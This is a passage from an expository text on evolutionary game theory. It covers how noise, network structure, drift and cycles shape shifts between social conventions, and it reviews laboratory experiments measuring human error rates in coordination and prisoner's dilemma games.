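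The potential, which counts 2 for each pair on A, 1 for each pair on B and 0 for a mixed pair, helps to explain their result. Suppose everyone starts on B on a square grid, where each user has four neighbours. The first user to install A lowers the potential by 4. A second user next to the first lowers it by another 1, and so does a third. But a fourth user who completes a small square has two A neighbours and so gains 2 by choosing A. The group can then keep growing without the potential ever falling more than 6 below its starting value, whether the grid has 100 users or a million.

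Now suppose each person's four neighbours are chosen at random from the whole population. Two neighbours of the same person then rarely know each other or share another neighbour, so each person who joins a group of A users typically has only one neighbour in it and lowers the potential by 1. The total loss therefore keeps rising until the group is a large part of the population. Under logit choice, the probability of such a sequence of errors falls exponentially with the total loss, so the wait grows exponentially with the number of users.

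Long-range links help a disease spread because a person can catch it from a single infected contact. They slow the spread of a convention, because a person with one A user among four contacts still prefers B, and links out of a group of A users expose its members to more B users. People with many contacts also slow a convention, since more of their contacts must adopt it before they do. A computer user with 100 neighbours would adopt A only after 34 of them had.

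Montanari and Saberi prove that the exponent of the waiting time is proportional to population size on random networks where everyone has at least three neighbours, provided A's advantage is small enough. The exponent stays bounded if people can be placed on a line, a map or another low-dimensional space so that all their links are short. On small-world networks, which combine a grid with some long-range links, the exponent grows at least roughly as fast as the logarithm of population size if distant links are rare enough compared with nearby ones. If distant links are more common, it is again proportional to population size.

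These results describe the limit in which noise vanishes, where every wait is very long in absolute terms because, even on a favourable network, a switch can't begin until an agent makes an error. As Kreindler and Young point out, the analysis therefore separates networks where the wait depends on population size from those where it doesn't, without showing that either kind of wait is short. However, Montanari and Saberi's simulations show the same differences between small-world networks at β of about 1, far from the limit.

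If agents make errors often enough and A pays enough more than B, a switch to A is fast whatever the shape of the network. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, consider networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. If the initial error rate is at least 5 percent and A pays over 83 percent more than B, the expected time until half the population plays A has an upper limit that holds for all such networks, whatever their size. For networks of any kind, they calculate that the expected time is under 80 choices per agent at the same error rates if A pays at least 150 percent more.

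The argument depends on finding the arrangement of A users that helps A least. Suppose half the population plays A, and the network divides people into those whose neighbours all play A and those whose neighbours all play B. With a 5 percent error rate and an 83 percent advantage, the first group chooses A 99.5 percent of the time and the second 5 percent of the time. The average is 52 percent, so the share of A is still expected to rise. If the same is true of every other arrangement with no more than half on A, the share of A rises on average until it passes one half.

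Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) seek the same kind of limit in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* because researchers seldom know a network exactly and people keep forming and dropping links. Such a limit describes the worst case, and close-knit groups can switch much faster.

A fast switch may also need some noise when contacts are partly local and partly random. In an example by Ellison and colleagues, agents on a ring respond to their two neighbours and two people drawn at random from the population. With the payoffs of the two computer systems, A is the best response if at least two of these four run it. Without errors, a few isolated clusters of A users would shrink and disappear, because a user at the end of a cluster has only one A neighbour and rarely draws another A user. But with an error rate above 6.5 percent, A takes over in a time that doesn't depend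 on population size. Errors create enough scattered A users for agents to encounter them in their random draws, and once A is more common, these draws account for most of its further spread.

### Switching in small steps

A cluster on a ring grows by one user at a time, and each step lasts long enough for the next to build on it. Ellison generalized this idea in 2000. If a population can move between two conventions through intermediate ones, the simultaneous errors at any point need only be enough for the next step, and the hardest step largely determines how long the switch takes.

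In the three-strategy game from the previous section, for example, more than 62.5 percent of agents have to choose strategy 3 by mistake for the population to go directly from all 1 to all 3. With 40 agents, each of whom makes that mistake with probability 0.1, the expected wait is about 2 × 10^16 periods. But errors by only 12.5 percent of agents are enough to move the population to all 2, and errors by 40 percent can then move it to all 3. The first step takes about five periods and the second about 11 million, so the total wait is more than a billion times shorter than for the direct switch.

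Strategy 2 makes this possible because it is itself a convention, and the agents can keep playing it until the second run of errors occurs. If best responses undid the first step immediately, the errors for both steps would have to happen together, and going through strategy 2 would have no advantage.

Binmore and Samuelson obtain small steps differently, by making learning itself unreliable. Their agents, called muddlers, drop a strategy when its payoff, which is partly random, falls below what they hoped for. They then usually copy a randomly chosen member of the population, but with a small probability they adopt the strategy that member is not using. Once such a mistake introduces a new strategy, unlucky payoffs and chance copying can spread it one agent at a time, even while it has a lower payoff than the old one.

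With 100 agents, a mutation rate of 0.001 and a convention that 33 simultaneous mutations would upset, Binmore and Samuelson give an expected wait of about 1.7 × 10^72 for agents who otherwise always best-respond, and about 300,000 for muddlers. The wait is shorter for muddlers because they need only one mutation to get started, after which their noisy learning produces the remaining changes in strategy, while best-responding agents have to make all 33 mistakes at once.

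The amount of noise in learning matters as much as its presence. The Fermi rule, under which agents copy others with a probability that depends on the difference in payoff, makes the effect easy to calculate. Its parameter β sets how strongly that difference affects copying. Suppose one of 100 computer users runs A and the rest run B. At β = 0, copying is random and A has one chance in 100 of taking over the group. At β = 0.3, the chance is one in a few thousand, and at β = 3 it is less than one in 10^21. The more reliably people copy those who earn more, the less likely A is to last until it earns more than B. In a larger group, A must also gain more users to reach that point, so population size still matters even when change happens through small steps of this kind.

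Noisy copying can also change which convention prevails. Agents who best-respond cross a basin of attraction in a single jump, so only its width matters. Noisy copiers cross it gradually against the pull of higher payoffs, so the strength of that pull matters too. Binmore and Samuelson show that their agents sometimes settle on the convention with the higher payoff even though the other is risk-dominant. A modeller who replaces best responses with noisy copying to get realistic waiting times therefore can't assume that the long-run predictions of best-response models still hold.

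Shared shocks can also shorten the wait, as the crashes in the dormitory did. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, study how long large populations take to get close to any equilibrium. They construct a game with three roles and eight strategies in total in which this time grows exponentially with population size if each agent's shocks are independent. If some shocks affect everyone who uses a strategy, the time stays bounded as the population grows. Surprisingly, even shocks that hold people back can have this effect, such as a breakdown in communications that temporarily prevents a group from learning the payoffs of the alternatives.

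### Temporary states that last

Where none of these shortcuts is available, a population may stay near one convention for longer than anyone could observe. The stationary distribution then describes a future too remote to matter, but the population's behaviour in the meantime can still be predictable. Physicists call such long-lived temporary states metastable. For example, water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it.

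*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* defines metastability precisely. Across many copies of the same population, the share of copies in each possible state forms a distribution. This distribution is metastable if the shares change by no more than a small amount over a long time. Unlike the stationary distribution, it may eventually drift away. For a metastable distribution to be useful for prediction, populations must also reach it quickly from many starting points.

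For two equally good strategies in a fully mixed population, the stationary distribution gives both conventions equal weight. When β is above the critical value, the time it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the population's state grows exponentially with the number of agents. If one strategy begins with a large enough lead and the noise is low enough, the population soon gets close to the convention for that strategy and stays there for a time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of agents. Someone who knew which strategy had the early lead could therefore predict the outcome almost with certainty, even though the payoffs alone give each convention a probability of one half.

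The same work finds metastable distributions for agents on a ring, both when the strategies are equally good and when one is risk-dominant. The population approaches one of these distributions from every starting point, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the number of agents.

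## Collective shifts without rival conventions

A jump between conventions requires two states that agents would stay in if nobody erred. Many populations lack such a pair because all their strategies give the same payoff, each strategy loses to another, or agents want to avoid whatever most of the others choose. Random errors can still move most of such a population from one strategy to another, although the shift seldom lasts.

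### Neutral drift

Suppose that two computer systems, A and B, give their users the same payoff whatever other people use. Four people share an office, and one of them runs A. In each period, a randomly chosen person copies the system of another randomly chosen person. The number of A users rises if a B user copies an A user and falls if the reverse happens. With i users of A among N people, each of these events has probability i(N − i) / (N(N − 1)), which is one quarter when one of four people runs A.

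A gain is therefore as likely as a loss, and the expected number of A users never changes. But copying continues until everyone runs the same system, so there are eventually either four A users or none. If A takes over with probability p, the expected final number is 4p. This must equal the starting number, 1, so p is one quarter. The same argument works for any group, so under neutral drift the probability that a strategy takes over equals its starting share.

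Drift is slow in large populations, but far faster than most jumps between conventions. Starting from an even split, 100 people make about 68 choices each, on average, before they all use the same system, and 1,000 people make about 690. This time grows in proportion to the population, while the time it takes to leave a convention typically grows exponentially.

Once everyone runs B, copying cannot bring A back, so further change requires errors. Suppose people install the unused system by mistake once in 100,000 choices. A population of 1,000 makes ten times as many mistakes as a population of 100, but each mistake is a tenth as likely to lead to a takeover. Takeovers therefore happen about once every 100,000 choices per person in both populations.

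### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Drift can also displace a strategy that no other strategy beats directly, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score more if they cooperate than if they both defect. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

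In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) study a finite population with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and mutation occasionally introduces another strategy. In *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010) analyse the same model with ten rounds per meeting. They subtract a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff because its users have to remember the last move. When that amount is 0.8, the payoffs are as follows.

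| Payoff to the player | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.2 | 8.3 | 29.2 |

The only convention is for everyone to defect, since a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 8.3 instead of 10. But if chance raises the share of tit-for-tat players above about 10 percent, they earn more than the defectors and take over. Unconditional cooperators then do slightly better, because they avoid the 0.8 deducted from tit-for-tat's payoff, and they gradually replace the tit-for-tat players. A defector among unconditional cooperators earns 50, so defection soon returns. Imhof and colleagues find that the population keeps repeating this cycle. They also show that it can spend essentially all its time on tit-for-tat, even though tit-for-tat is not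 an equilibrium, because the long-run average depends on how long each stage lasts.

If using tit-for-tat did not reduce an agent's payoff, it would earn as much as unconditional cooperation while nobody defects, and the shares of the two strategies would drift. A defector would not earn more than the others when everyone played tit-for-tat, but it would once unconditional cooperators exceeded 44 percent of the population. In a population of 100, that takes 45 unconditional cooperators, and the successors of a single one reach that number by drift with probability 1 in 45, by the same argument as in the office example.

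Such a route, in which a neutral strategy opens the way for another, is called an indirect invasion. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports García and van Veelen's finding that indirect invasions make up more than 80 percent of the transitions in simulated populations of over 500. This result also helps answer the objection that the cycle might be an artifact of hand-picking three strategies. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recommends that modellers choose an unbiased set of strategies, but a different set need not stop the cycling. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, theory predicts that no strategy is stable, however the modeller represents strategies.

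Neutral drift also provides a benchmark for judging whether payoffs help a newcomer. In a related version of the game, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that a single tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 has a 0.013 probability of taking over from defectors. The probability under drift alone would be 0.01, so payoffs help, but chance still eliminates the newcomer nearly 99 times in 100.

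### How noise sustains a cycle

Cycles like these cannot occur in games with a potential. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, explain that every improving move in such a game raises the potential, so a series of improving moves can never return to its starting point. In rock-paper-scissors, a series of improving moves can form a cycle. If one player shows rock and the other paper, the first gains by changing to scissors, the second then gains by changing to rock, and four more such changes bring them back to rock and paper.

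The swings in this loop may shrink until both players choose each option a third of the time. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) shows how noise can keep them going. Two players repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors, in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each player keeps a score for every option and chooses by a logit rule applied to the scores. After every N rounds, the players reduce their old scores by a fraction λ, which represents forgetting, and add the average payoff each option would have earned against the opponent's actual moves in those rounds.

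With very large N, the players see each other's true probabilities and the learning has no noise. Near the point where all options are equally likely, the behaviour of small deviations depends on the two numbers

1 − λ ± iΓ/√3,

where Γ measures how strongly choices respond to scores and i is the square root of −1. The imaginary part makes the deviations rotate. They shrink if the absolute value of these numbers is below 1, and grow if it is above 1. With Γ = 0.1, the swings die out if λ is greater than about 0.0017. At λ = 0.01, one rotation takes about 108 updates, during which the deviation shrinks by about 60 percent. After five rotations, only about 1 percent of it is left.

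If the players update after only ten rounds, however, each sees an unrepresentative sample of the other's moves. An opponent who plays all three options with equal probability will still play rock five or more times in ten rounds about 21 percent of the time. Such samples keep pushing the players away from the centre, and the learning process turns these pushes into rotations, much as random gusts keep a pendulum swinging at its own frequency. For the values above, a linear approximation gives a typical deviation of about 7 percentage points in the probability of playing rock. Galla's simulations show the same sustained oscillations. Researchers call them quasi-cycles because, unlike limit cycles, they would die out without noise.

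Sampling errors alone do not produce quasi-cycles. When Galla's players face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in every round, the errors only scatter defection rates around a steady value, because the game has no cycle of best responses. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) finds quasi-cycles in both rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, even under a learning rule designed to converge.

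Bladon and colleagues find the same mechanism in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutation turns 1 percent of offspring into each of the other two strategies. An infinitely large population would settle on a fixed mixture of the three strategies. A population of 12,000 instead oscillates around that mixture, and each oscillation takes roughly 125 opportunities for replacement per player. As with other fluctuations from independent events, the size of the swings is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, but amplification can make them much larger. In a population of 10,000, ordinary chance would move the shares by about 1 percentage point, whereas quasi-cycles can be about as large as the shares themselves.

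The amplification is strongest when error-free adjustment damps the swings only weakly. In the standard equation for an infinite population with the payoffs in the table, the mixture becomes unstable if the mutation rate falls below about 0.16 percent for each alternative strategy. Near such a threshold, small changes in the error rate can greatly alter the size of the swings. Noise can also affect the timing of a cycle that would exist without it, as Yang, Rogers and Dawes find for rock-paper-scissors in finite populations in *Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance*.

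### Cycles in the laboratory

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested whether people cycle too. In each of 11 sessions, eight students played against the group's average choice in 180-second periods. They could choose any mixture of the three options by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed the current payoffs. In one treatment, a student's mixture moved gradually towards the point clicked, taking ten seconds to cross from one corner to another. In other treatments, the mixture moved at once, or students chose simultaneously in 20 rounds of nine seconds.

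The games all had the same Nash equilibrium, with shares of 25, 25 and 50 percent, but theory predicts that as players learn, the cycles will persist in the unstable games and die out in the stable one. In the unstable games, a tie paid nearly as much as a win, which draws players towards the corners of the triangle, where most people choose the same option and ties are common. In the stable game, a tie paid only a little more than a loss.

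When the students could adjust continuously, they cycled clearly in the unstable games, and they reversed direction when Cason and colleagues reversed the order in which the options beat one another. More surprisingly, they kept cycling in the stable game. To measure direction, the researchers drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average choice crossed it each way. In the stable game with instant adjustment, it crossed 24.1 times per period in one direction and 5.8 times in the other. The swings were smaller than in the unstable games and usually shrank over successive periods, but even in later periods the group typically stayed about 0.10 from the equilibrium.

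Quasi-cycles would explain this result, since the idiosyncrasies of eight people hardly average out. But Cason and colleagues suggest another explanation. If people move too far towards the current best response, they overshoot, and the cycle persists even without noise. In one version of their model, the stable game settles down only if the group closes less than 30 percent of the gap to its target in each step. Treatments with larger steps generally produced larger swings, as this explanation predicts, although Cason and colleagues worked out the prediction after collecting the data. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because every group had eight members. An experiment with larger groups could, because quasi-cycles should shrink as the group grows, while cycles caused by overshooting need not.

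Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles when students played the stable game in simultaneous rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in the counting method, looks for crossings throughout the triangle, and reports significant cycles in all the treatments with simultaneous rounds.

### Crowding in minority games

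In a minority game, agents do best by choosing what most others avoid, such as the emptier of two roads. Neither option can become a convention, because an option that everyone chooses is the worse one. Large groups can still move together for a while. In *Managing catastrophic changes in a collective*, Lamper, Jefferies and colleagues (2002) simulated 101 agents who repeatedly chose between options A and B or sat out. All of them saw which option had won each of the last three rounds. Each agent had two randomly assigned strategies, each listing what to choose after each of the eight possible histories.

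Each agent scored its strategies by how well each would have predicted the winner over the last 60 rounds. It played the better one if that strategy's score was high enough and otherwise sat out. The only randomness came from coin tosses, which settled ties between an agent's strategies and ties between the options.

Most of the time the choices looked random, but occasionally the agents crowded onto one option for several rounds. These movements were much more common than they would be if the agents chose independently. The simulation's estimated tail index was 3.7, which means that doubling the size of a large movement made it only about 13 times rarer. Under a normal distribution, a movement of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three.

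Lamper and colleagues found that no single coin toss immediately caused one of these movements. The movements built up through correlations among agents who saw the same history and used overlapping strategies. For example, if A has usually won after three wins in a row for B, strategies that choose A in that situation have high scores. When B next wins three times in a row, most active agents choose A, which becomes crowded, so B wins again. The last three winners are still all B, so the same agents choose A again. Their strategies lose a point each time, and the crowding ends once they have lost their lead.

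In a coordination game, by contrast, an observer can identify the error that took the population past its threshold. Here, the agents' scores make them ready to move together well before they do, and the history that triggers the move results from everyone's choices. Coin tosses still matter, because without them the game would eventually repeat the same sequence forever. An early toss could also have changed everything that followed, since the finding rules out a toss only as the immediate trigger.

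### When averages become unreliable

Correlations among agents also undermine equations that follow only the average number of people using each strategy. Helbing derives such equations from individual choices in *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* and works out when they fail. The rate at which people change strategy usually depends non-linearly on the current share using each one, so the average rate across many possible populations differs from the rate in a population with average shares. The difference is negligible when the populations have similar shares, and it grows as their shares diverge.

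Helbing measures the spread by the covariances between the numbers of people using different strategies. For a single strategy, the measure is the variance of its number of users divided by the square of the average number. The ordinary equations fail once this ratio exceeds about 0.04. Corrected equations, which include the variances as well as the averages, stay usable for longer, until the ratio exceeds about 0.12. If a strategy has 50 users on average in a population of 100, these limits correspond to standard deviations of 10 and about 17 users.

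A small correlation between people's choices is enough to reach them. If 100 people choose independently and are equally likely to pick either strategy, the ratio is 0.01. An average correlation of 0.03 between two people's choices raises it to 0.04, and one of 0.11 raises it to 0.12.

Helbing's example is a crowd of pedestrians who pass one another on the left or on the right. Both sides are equally good if everyone agrees. People imitate those who do better, and also change sides spontaneously at a rate W. Helbing defines

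κ = 1 − 4W / (νC),

where ν is how often people meet and C is the benefit of matching. As under logit choice, conventions form only if there is little enough noise, which here means that κ is positive. One side then gains a majority, and the two shares differ by √κ. With κ = 0.8, about 95 percent of people end up on the same side. Across many crowds that all began evenly split, however, the average share on the right remains 50 percent, which describes none of them. The ratio of variance to squared average is then about 0.8, far beyond both limits.

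Rapidly growing covariances may therefore signal that conventions are forming, but drift produces them too. When 100 people who start evenly split copy one another at random, the ratio passes 0.04 after about two choices each and 0.12 after about six. The average share is still exactly right, but it soon becomes a poor guide to any particular population. Helbing notes that in a large population, the ordinary equations still describe the most probable course of events after they stop describing the average.

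### Telling drift, cycles and jumps apart

A rise from 20 to 80 percent in the share of people using A could be drift, part of a noisy cycle or a jump between conventions. If the number of people is known, the speed of the rise gives a first indication of which it is. Among 100 people who copy at random, the share typically moves by about 7 percentage points in the time each person takes to choose once, so drift is very unlikely to produce the whole rise within five choices per person. Among 1,000 people, the share typically moves by only about 2 points.

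The overall distribution of strategy shares is a weak test of whether a population is jumping between two conventions or drifting. A population that jumps is nearly always close to one convention, but a drifting population with very rare errors also spends most of its time with everyone using the same strategy. The response to small departures is a better test. If 10 percent of people leave a convention, best responses tend to bring them back, whereas under drift that group is as likely to grow as to shrink.

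In a cycle, the next change depends on the shares of all the strategies. When 30 percent of a population plays rock, that share should tend to rise if most of the others play scissors and fall if most play paper. Cason and colleagues counted rotations in each direction, which tests for this pattern because drift has no preferred direction. A cycle also has a typical period, whereas the time between jumps is highly irregular. But the record has to cover several periods to show this difference. Bladon and colleagues warn that an observer who watches for much less than one period may see cooperation dominate throughout and mistake a phase of the cycle for a lasting state.

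The three are easiest to tell apart by comparing populations of different sizes. In a population five times as large, drift to uniformity takes about five times as long. A quasi-cycle keeps roughly the same period, but its swings are less than half as wide, while a limit cycle's swings stay the same width. The wait for a jump between conventions can become thousands of times longer, as it did in the earlier example of two equally good strategies.

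## What errors people make in experiments

In laboratory coordination games, people choose their best response more than 90 percent of the time. They err less when an error would reduce their payoff more, broadly as logit choice predicts. But some people err much more than others, and many errors look like attempts to pull the group towards an outcome the person prefers. An experimenter has to define the error-free choice before counting errors. In most of the experiments below, it is the best response to what the others chose in the previous round.

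### Coordination on a ring

*A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) analyses two experiments that *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) describes in detail. In each group, 20 people chose between red and blue for 150 rounds. A computer arranged them in a ring and linked each person to four neighbours. Participants earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own colour, which was red for half of them and blue for the rest. The bonus was one unit in some groups and three in others. Participants saw what their neighbours had just chosen, but they didn't know their neighbours' payoffs or the shape of the network.

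The two colours never had equal payoffs, so every choice after the first round was either a best response or an error. Across 13 groups, 96 percent of choices were best responses. Mäs and Helbing estimate β at 1.5 per unit of payoff. With that value, people choose the worse colour 18 percent of the time when its payoff is lower by one unit, 1.1 percent of the time when it is lower by three units, and about once in 1,800 choices when it is lower by five.

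The average error rate of 4 percent therefore combines very different situations. In a group with the small bonus, an error lowers a person's payoff by only one unit while their neighbours are evenly split between the colours. Once the whole group has the same colour, an error lowers it by three or five units, depending on whether the person likes that colour. By the fitted formula, the error rate falls from 18 percent to about 0.6 percent when the group agrees.

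Mäs and Nax found little clustering of errors in time or among neighbours, which supports the usual assumption that errors are independent. They also found that individuals differed, and that error rates varied with recent payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error. Mäs and Helbing show some exceptions to independence, such as a participant who chose red round after round, apparently to impose it on neighbours, even though the neighbours' choices made blue the better response.

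### When people want different conventions

Such campaigns were more common in Lim and Neary (2016), *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. Twelve groups of 20 students played for 200 rounds, and each student's payoff depended on how many of the other 19 made the same choice. Some students preferred everyone to choose a, and the others preferred everyone to choose b. In the first of three games, 11 students would each earn 57 points if everyone chose a and 43 if everyone chose b, while the other nine would each earn 33 and 67. All the students knew these payoffs, and after every round they learned how many people had chosen a and b. Besides the two conventions, each game had a third equilibrium in which every student chose their own favourite.

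The error rate was 10.8 percent in the first game, 5.7 percent in the second and 6.4 percent in the third, and it fell as the rounds went on. Most errors came from people who disliked the choice that currently earned them the most points. When *a* was the best response in the first game, students who preferred *b* departed from it 21 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for those who preferred *a*. The size of the loss could explain part of this gap, since a student who departs from *a* when everyone else plays it loses 33 points if they prefer *b* and 57 if they prefer *a*. But in exit surveys, some students said they had meant to signal their unhappiness to the others.

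Students also tended to repeat their errors. In the first game, they erred 53 percent of the time if they had erred in the previous round, and 3 percent of the time if they had chosen a best response. Lim and Neary take this as a sign that the errors were intentional. But stable differences between people could produce the same pattern, because a few students who erred in most rounds would account for most of the repeats. In either case, repeated errors can accumulate over several rounds, as they did in the dormitory with inertia.

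An experimenter can't easily tell a deliberate departure from a slip when subjects have only two options, so Hwang, Lim and colleagues offered five contracts in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*. In each of five sessions, two populations of ten students played for 200 rounds, and the computer paired students from different populations. A pair earned something only if both chose the same contract, and contracts that paid one side more paid the other side less. Students didn't know what the other side earned.

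Best responses again made up over 90 percent of choices. Of the 1,012 errors, 844 (83 percent) were demands for a better contract than the best response offered. This percentage exaggerates the bias because students whose best response paid them little made most of the errors. Most other contracts would have paid these students more, so about 62 percent of errors would have been demands for a better contract even if students had erred at random. The difference between 62 and 83 percent still shows that many errors were deliberate.

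### Why a prisoner's dilemma gives much higher rates

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports far more noise. Sixteen students played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds on a grid that wrapped around at the edges, so that each had four neighbours. Each student chose once per round whether to cooperate or defect with all four neighbours. Against each neighbour, a student earned €0.30 if both cooperated, €0.10 if both defected, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. After each round, students saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

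The error-free rule here was to copy the best-paid strategy in the neighbourhood. When all four neighbours made the same choice as the student, there was no other strategy to copy, so any switch counted as spontaneous. The estimated probability of such a switch was 0.28 from cooperation to defection, based on only 45 cases, and 0.25 from defection to cooperation, based on 1,400 cases.

| Experiment | Game | Group | Rounds | What counts as an error | Rate |
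|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäs and Nax | Coordination with four neighbours | 20 | 150 | Not the best response to the neighbours' last choices | 4% |
| Lim and Neary | Coordination with the whole group | 20 | 200 | Not the best response to the group's last choices | 8% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Choice of one of five contracts | 10 and 10 | 200 | Not the best response to the other side's last choices | 7% |
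| Traulsen and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours | 16 | 25 | A change of strategy when all neighbours play the same one | 25–28% |

The choice of baseline rule explains the 28 percent error rate for cooperators. A student who defects among four cooperators earns €1.60 instead of €1.20, so defecting is a best response. It counts as noise only because nobody nearby was defecting, and it would not count as an error by the standard of the coordination experiments.

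The baseline doesn't explain the rate for defectors. Someone who starts to cooperate among four defectors earns nothing instead of €0.40, which is an error under either rule. Lower stakes don't explain the rate either. Traulsen and colleagues paid for every round, so this error cost the full €0.40. Mäs and Helbing paid two Swiss francs per unit for three randomly chosen rounds out of 150, so an error of one unit cost 0.04 francs on average. Students in the prisoner's dilemma made errors more often, even though their errors were much more expensive.

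The game itself is a more likely reason. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma benefits all four neighbours, so a student may do it out of generosity or in the hope that they will reciprocate. In a coordination game, someone who fails to match their neighbours usually hurts the neighbours as well as themselves. If students had mainly hoped for reciprocity, they should have cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with neighbours who changed every round, but Traulsen and colleagues found no significant difference. Generosity or curiosity therefore seems more plausible, and both would count as noise in a model that includes only monetary payoffs.

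Errors also become less common with experience. At the start, 38 percent of choices didn't fit the rule of copying the best-paid strategy. This share fell by about 4 percent of its value each round, to about 15 percent in the last round. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been below 6 percent by round 50. An average over 25 rounds therefore can't be used as the error rate of people who have lived with a convention for years.

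A bad baseline can also mislead in coordination games. In their second experiment, Mäs and Helbing linked each person only to people with the other favourite colour. If everyone starts with their favourite colour, all four neighbours have the opposite one, and the best response is to change. But if everyone changes at once, they all mismatch again, so people who best-respond to the previous round would alternate forever. Participants soon stopped doing this. Mäs and Helbing had to count their refusals to change as errors, although these people predicted their neighbours' choices better than the best-response rule did. All three groups with the small bonus quickly agreed on one colour, whereas a logit model with random errors predicted that they would keep alternating throughout the experiment.

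### Misperceived payoffs

People may also err because they misjudge the payoffs. Frydman and Nunnari (2025) call this cognitive noise and studied it in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* with 300 people recruited online. In each of 300 rounds, the computer paired people at random, and each person decided whether to invest. Investing paid 63 if the partner also invested and 47 if not. Not investing paid θ, an amount that appeared on the screen and changed from round to round. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from one another.

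If θ is between 47 and 63 and both people perceive it exactly, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does. Small errors in perceiving θ can leave only one equilibrium when everyone makes them and knows that others do too.

Someone who perceives less than 47 invests, whatever the partner does. Someone who perceives exactly 47 thinks the partner is as likely to have perceived less as more, and so expects the partner to invest at least half the time. Investing then pays at least 55 on average, the midpoint between 47 and 63, so this person invests too. So does someone who perceives slightly more than 47, because people who perceive less will invest. Repeating the argument raises the cutoff until it reaches 55, where investing no longer pays more. The same argument lowers the cutoff from 63 to 55, because someone who perceives 63 expects the partner to stay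 out at least half the time.

Everyone therefore invests when θ is below 55 and stays out when it is above 55, which is also the risk-dominant choice for every θ. The argument holds only if the noise is small enough, whereas quantal response equilibrium has a single solution when noise is large. The argument also applies to people who must work out from the payoffs what a stranger will do. In a population with an established convention, people can see what others do, so misperceived payoffs needn't remove the alternative convention.

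Frydman and Nunnari tested the theory by varying how widely θ ranged. If people have limited capacity to process numbers, they should perceive each number less precisely when the numbers vary more. The standard deviation of θ was about 4.5 for half the participants and 20 for the rest. For values between 47 and 63, the probability of investing fell by 6.2 percentage points per point of θ in the narrow condition and by 4.0 in the wide one. Quantal response equilibrium with a fixed noise level predicts no difference, because the payoffs for a given θ are the same in both conditions. The cognitive-noise model fitted the data better, but it exaggerates the effect. It assumes that noise grows in proportion to the standard deviation of θ, which would make perception about 4.5 times as noisy in the wide condition. The measured slopes differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

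To find out how much of the noise came from misperception, Frydman and Nunnari had another 100 people play the wide version against a computer. They told these participants that the computer would invest only if θ was below 55, which removed any doubt about what their partner would do. For values between 47 and 63, they departed from the same cutoff 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for people with human partners. Frydman and Nunnari conclude that misperception accounts for about half of the noise.

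That fraction depends on which rounds Frydman and Nunnari include. Over all values of θ, the rates were 11.8 and 17.7 percent, which would put misperception's share at two thirds. They warn that the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. The 31.8 percent also isn't purely an error rate, because at θ = 58 someone who expects a human partner to invest is right to invest too, even though this departs from the cutoff.

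### Which model of errors the data support

None of the standard models fits all the experiments. The uniform-error model describes individuals worst, because in every coordination experiment some people erred much more often than others in the same situation, or the same people erred more often when errors reduced their payoffs less. Small samples can't explain all the errors either. Frydman and Nunnari's participants failed to invest 8.5 percent of the time when θ was below 47, and invested 12.8 percent of the time when it was above 63. Both choices are wrong whatever the partner does, so no mistaken belief about the partner can justify them.

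Logit choice fits the ring experiments well, but Lim and Neary reject it for their own experiments. Logit choice implies that people err less when the best response pays more, and err more when the alternative pays more. They did not find both effects in any session. They conclude that errors depend on the payoff of the best response but not on the payoff of the alternative.

Their data can't establish this firmly. Each additional person who chooses a raises the payoff of a and lowers the payoff of b by fixed amounts. So for students with the same preference and the same best response, a change in one payoff always comes with a change in the other, and only comparisons between different kinds of students or different conventions can separate their effects. The pooled results also show a clear effect of the best response's payoff in only one of the three games.

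The experimental results are more consistent about who makes the errors. Hwang and colleagues note that in both earlier studies, people who did relatively badly under the current convention made most of the errors. In their own experiment, students made errors about 11 percent of the time when their best response was a contract under which their side did badly, and 2 or 3 percent of the time when it was one under which their side did well. This looks like the pattern behind Bergin and Lipman's objection, in which dissatisfied people experiment more.

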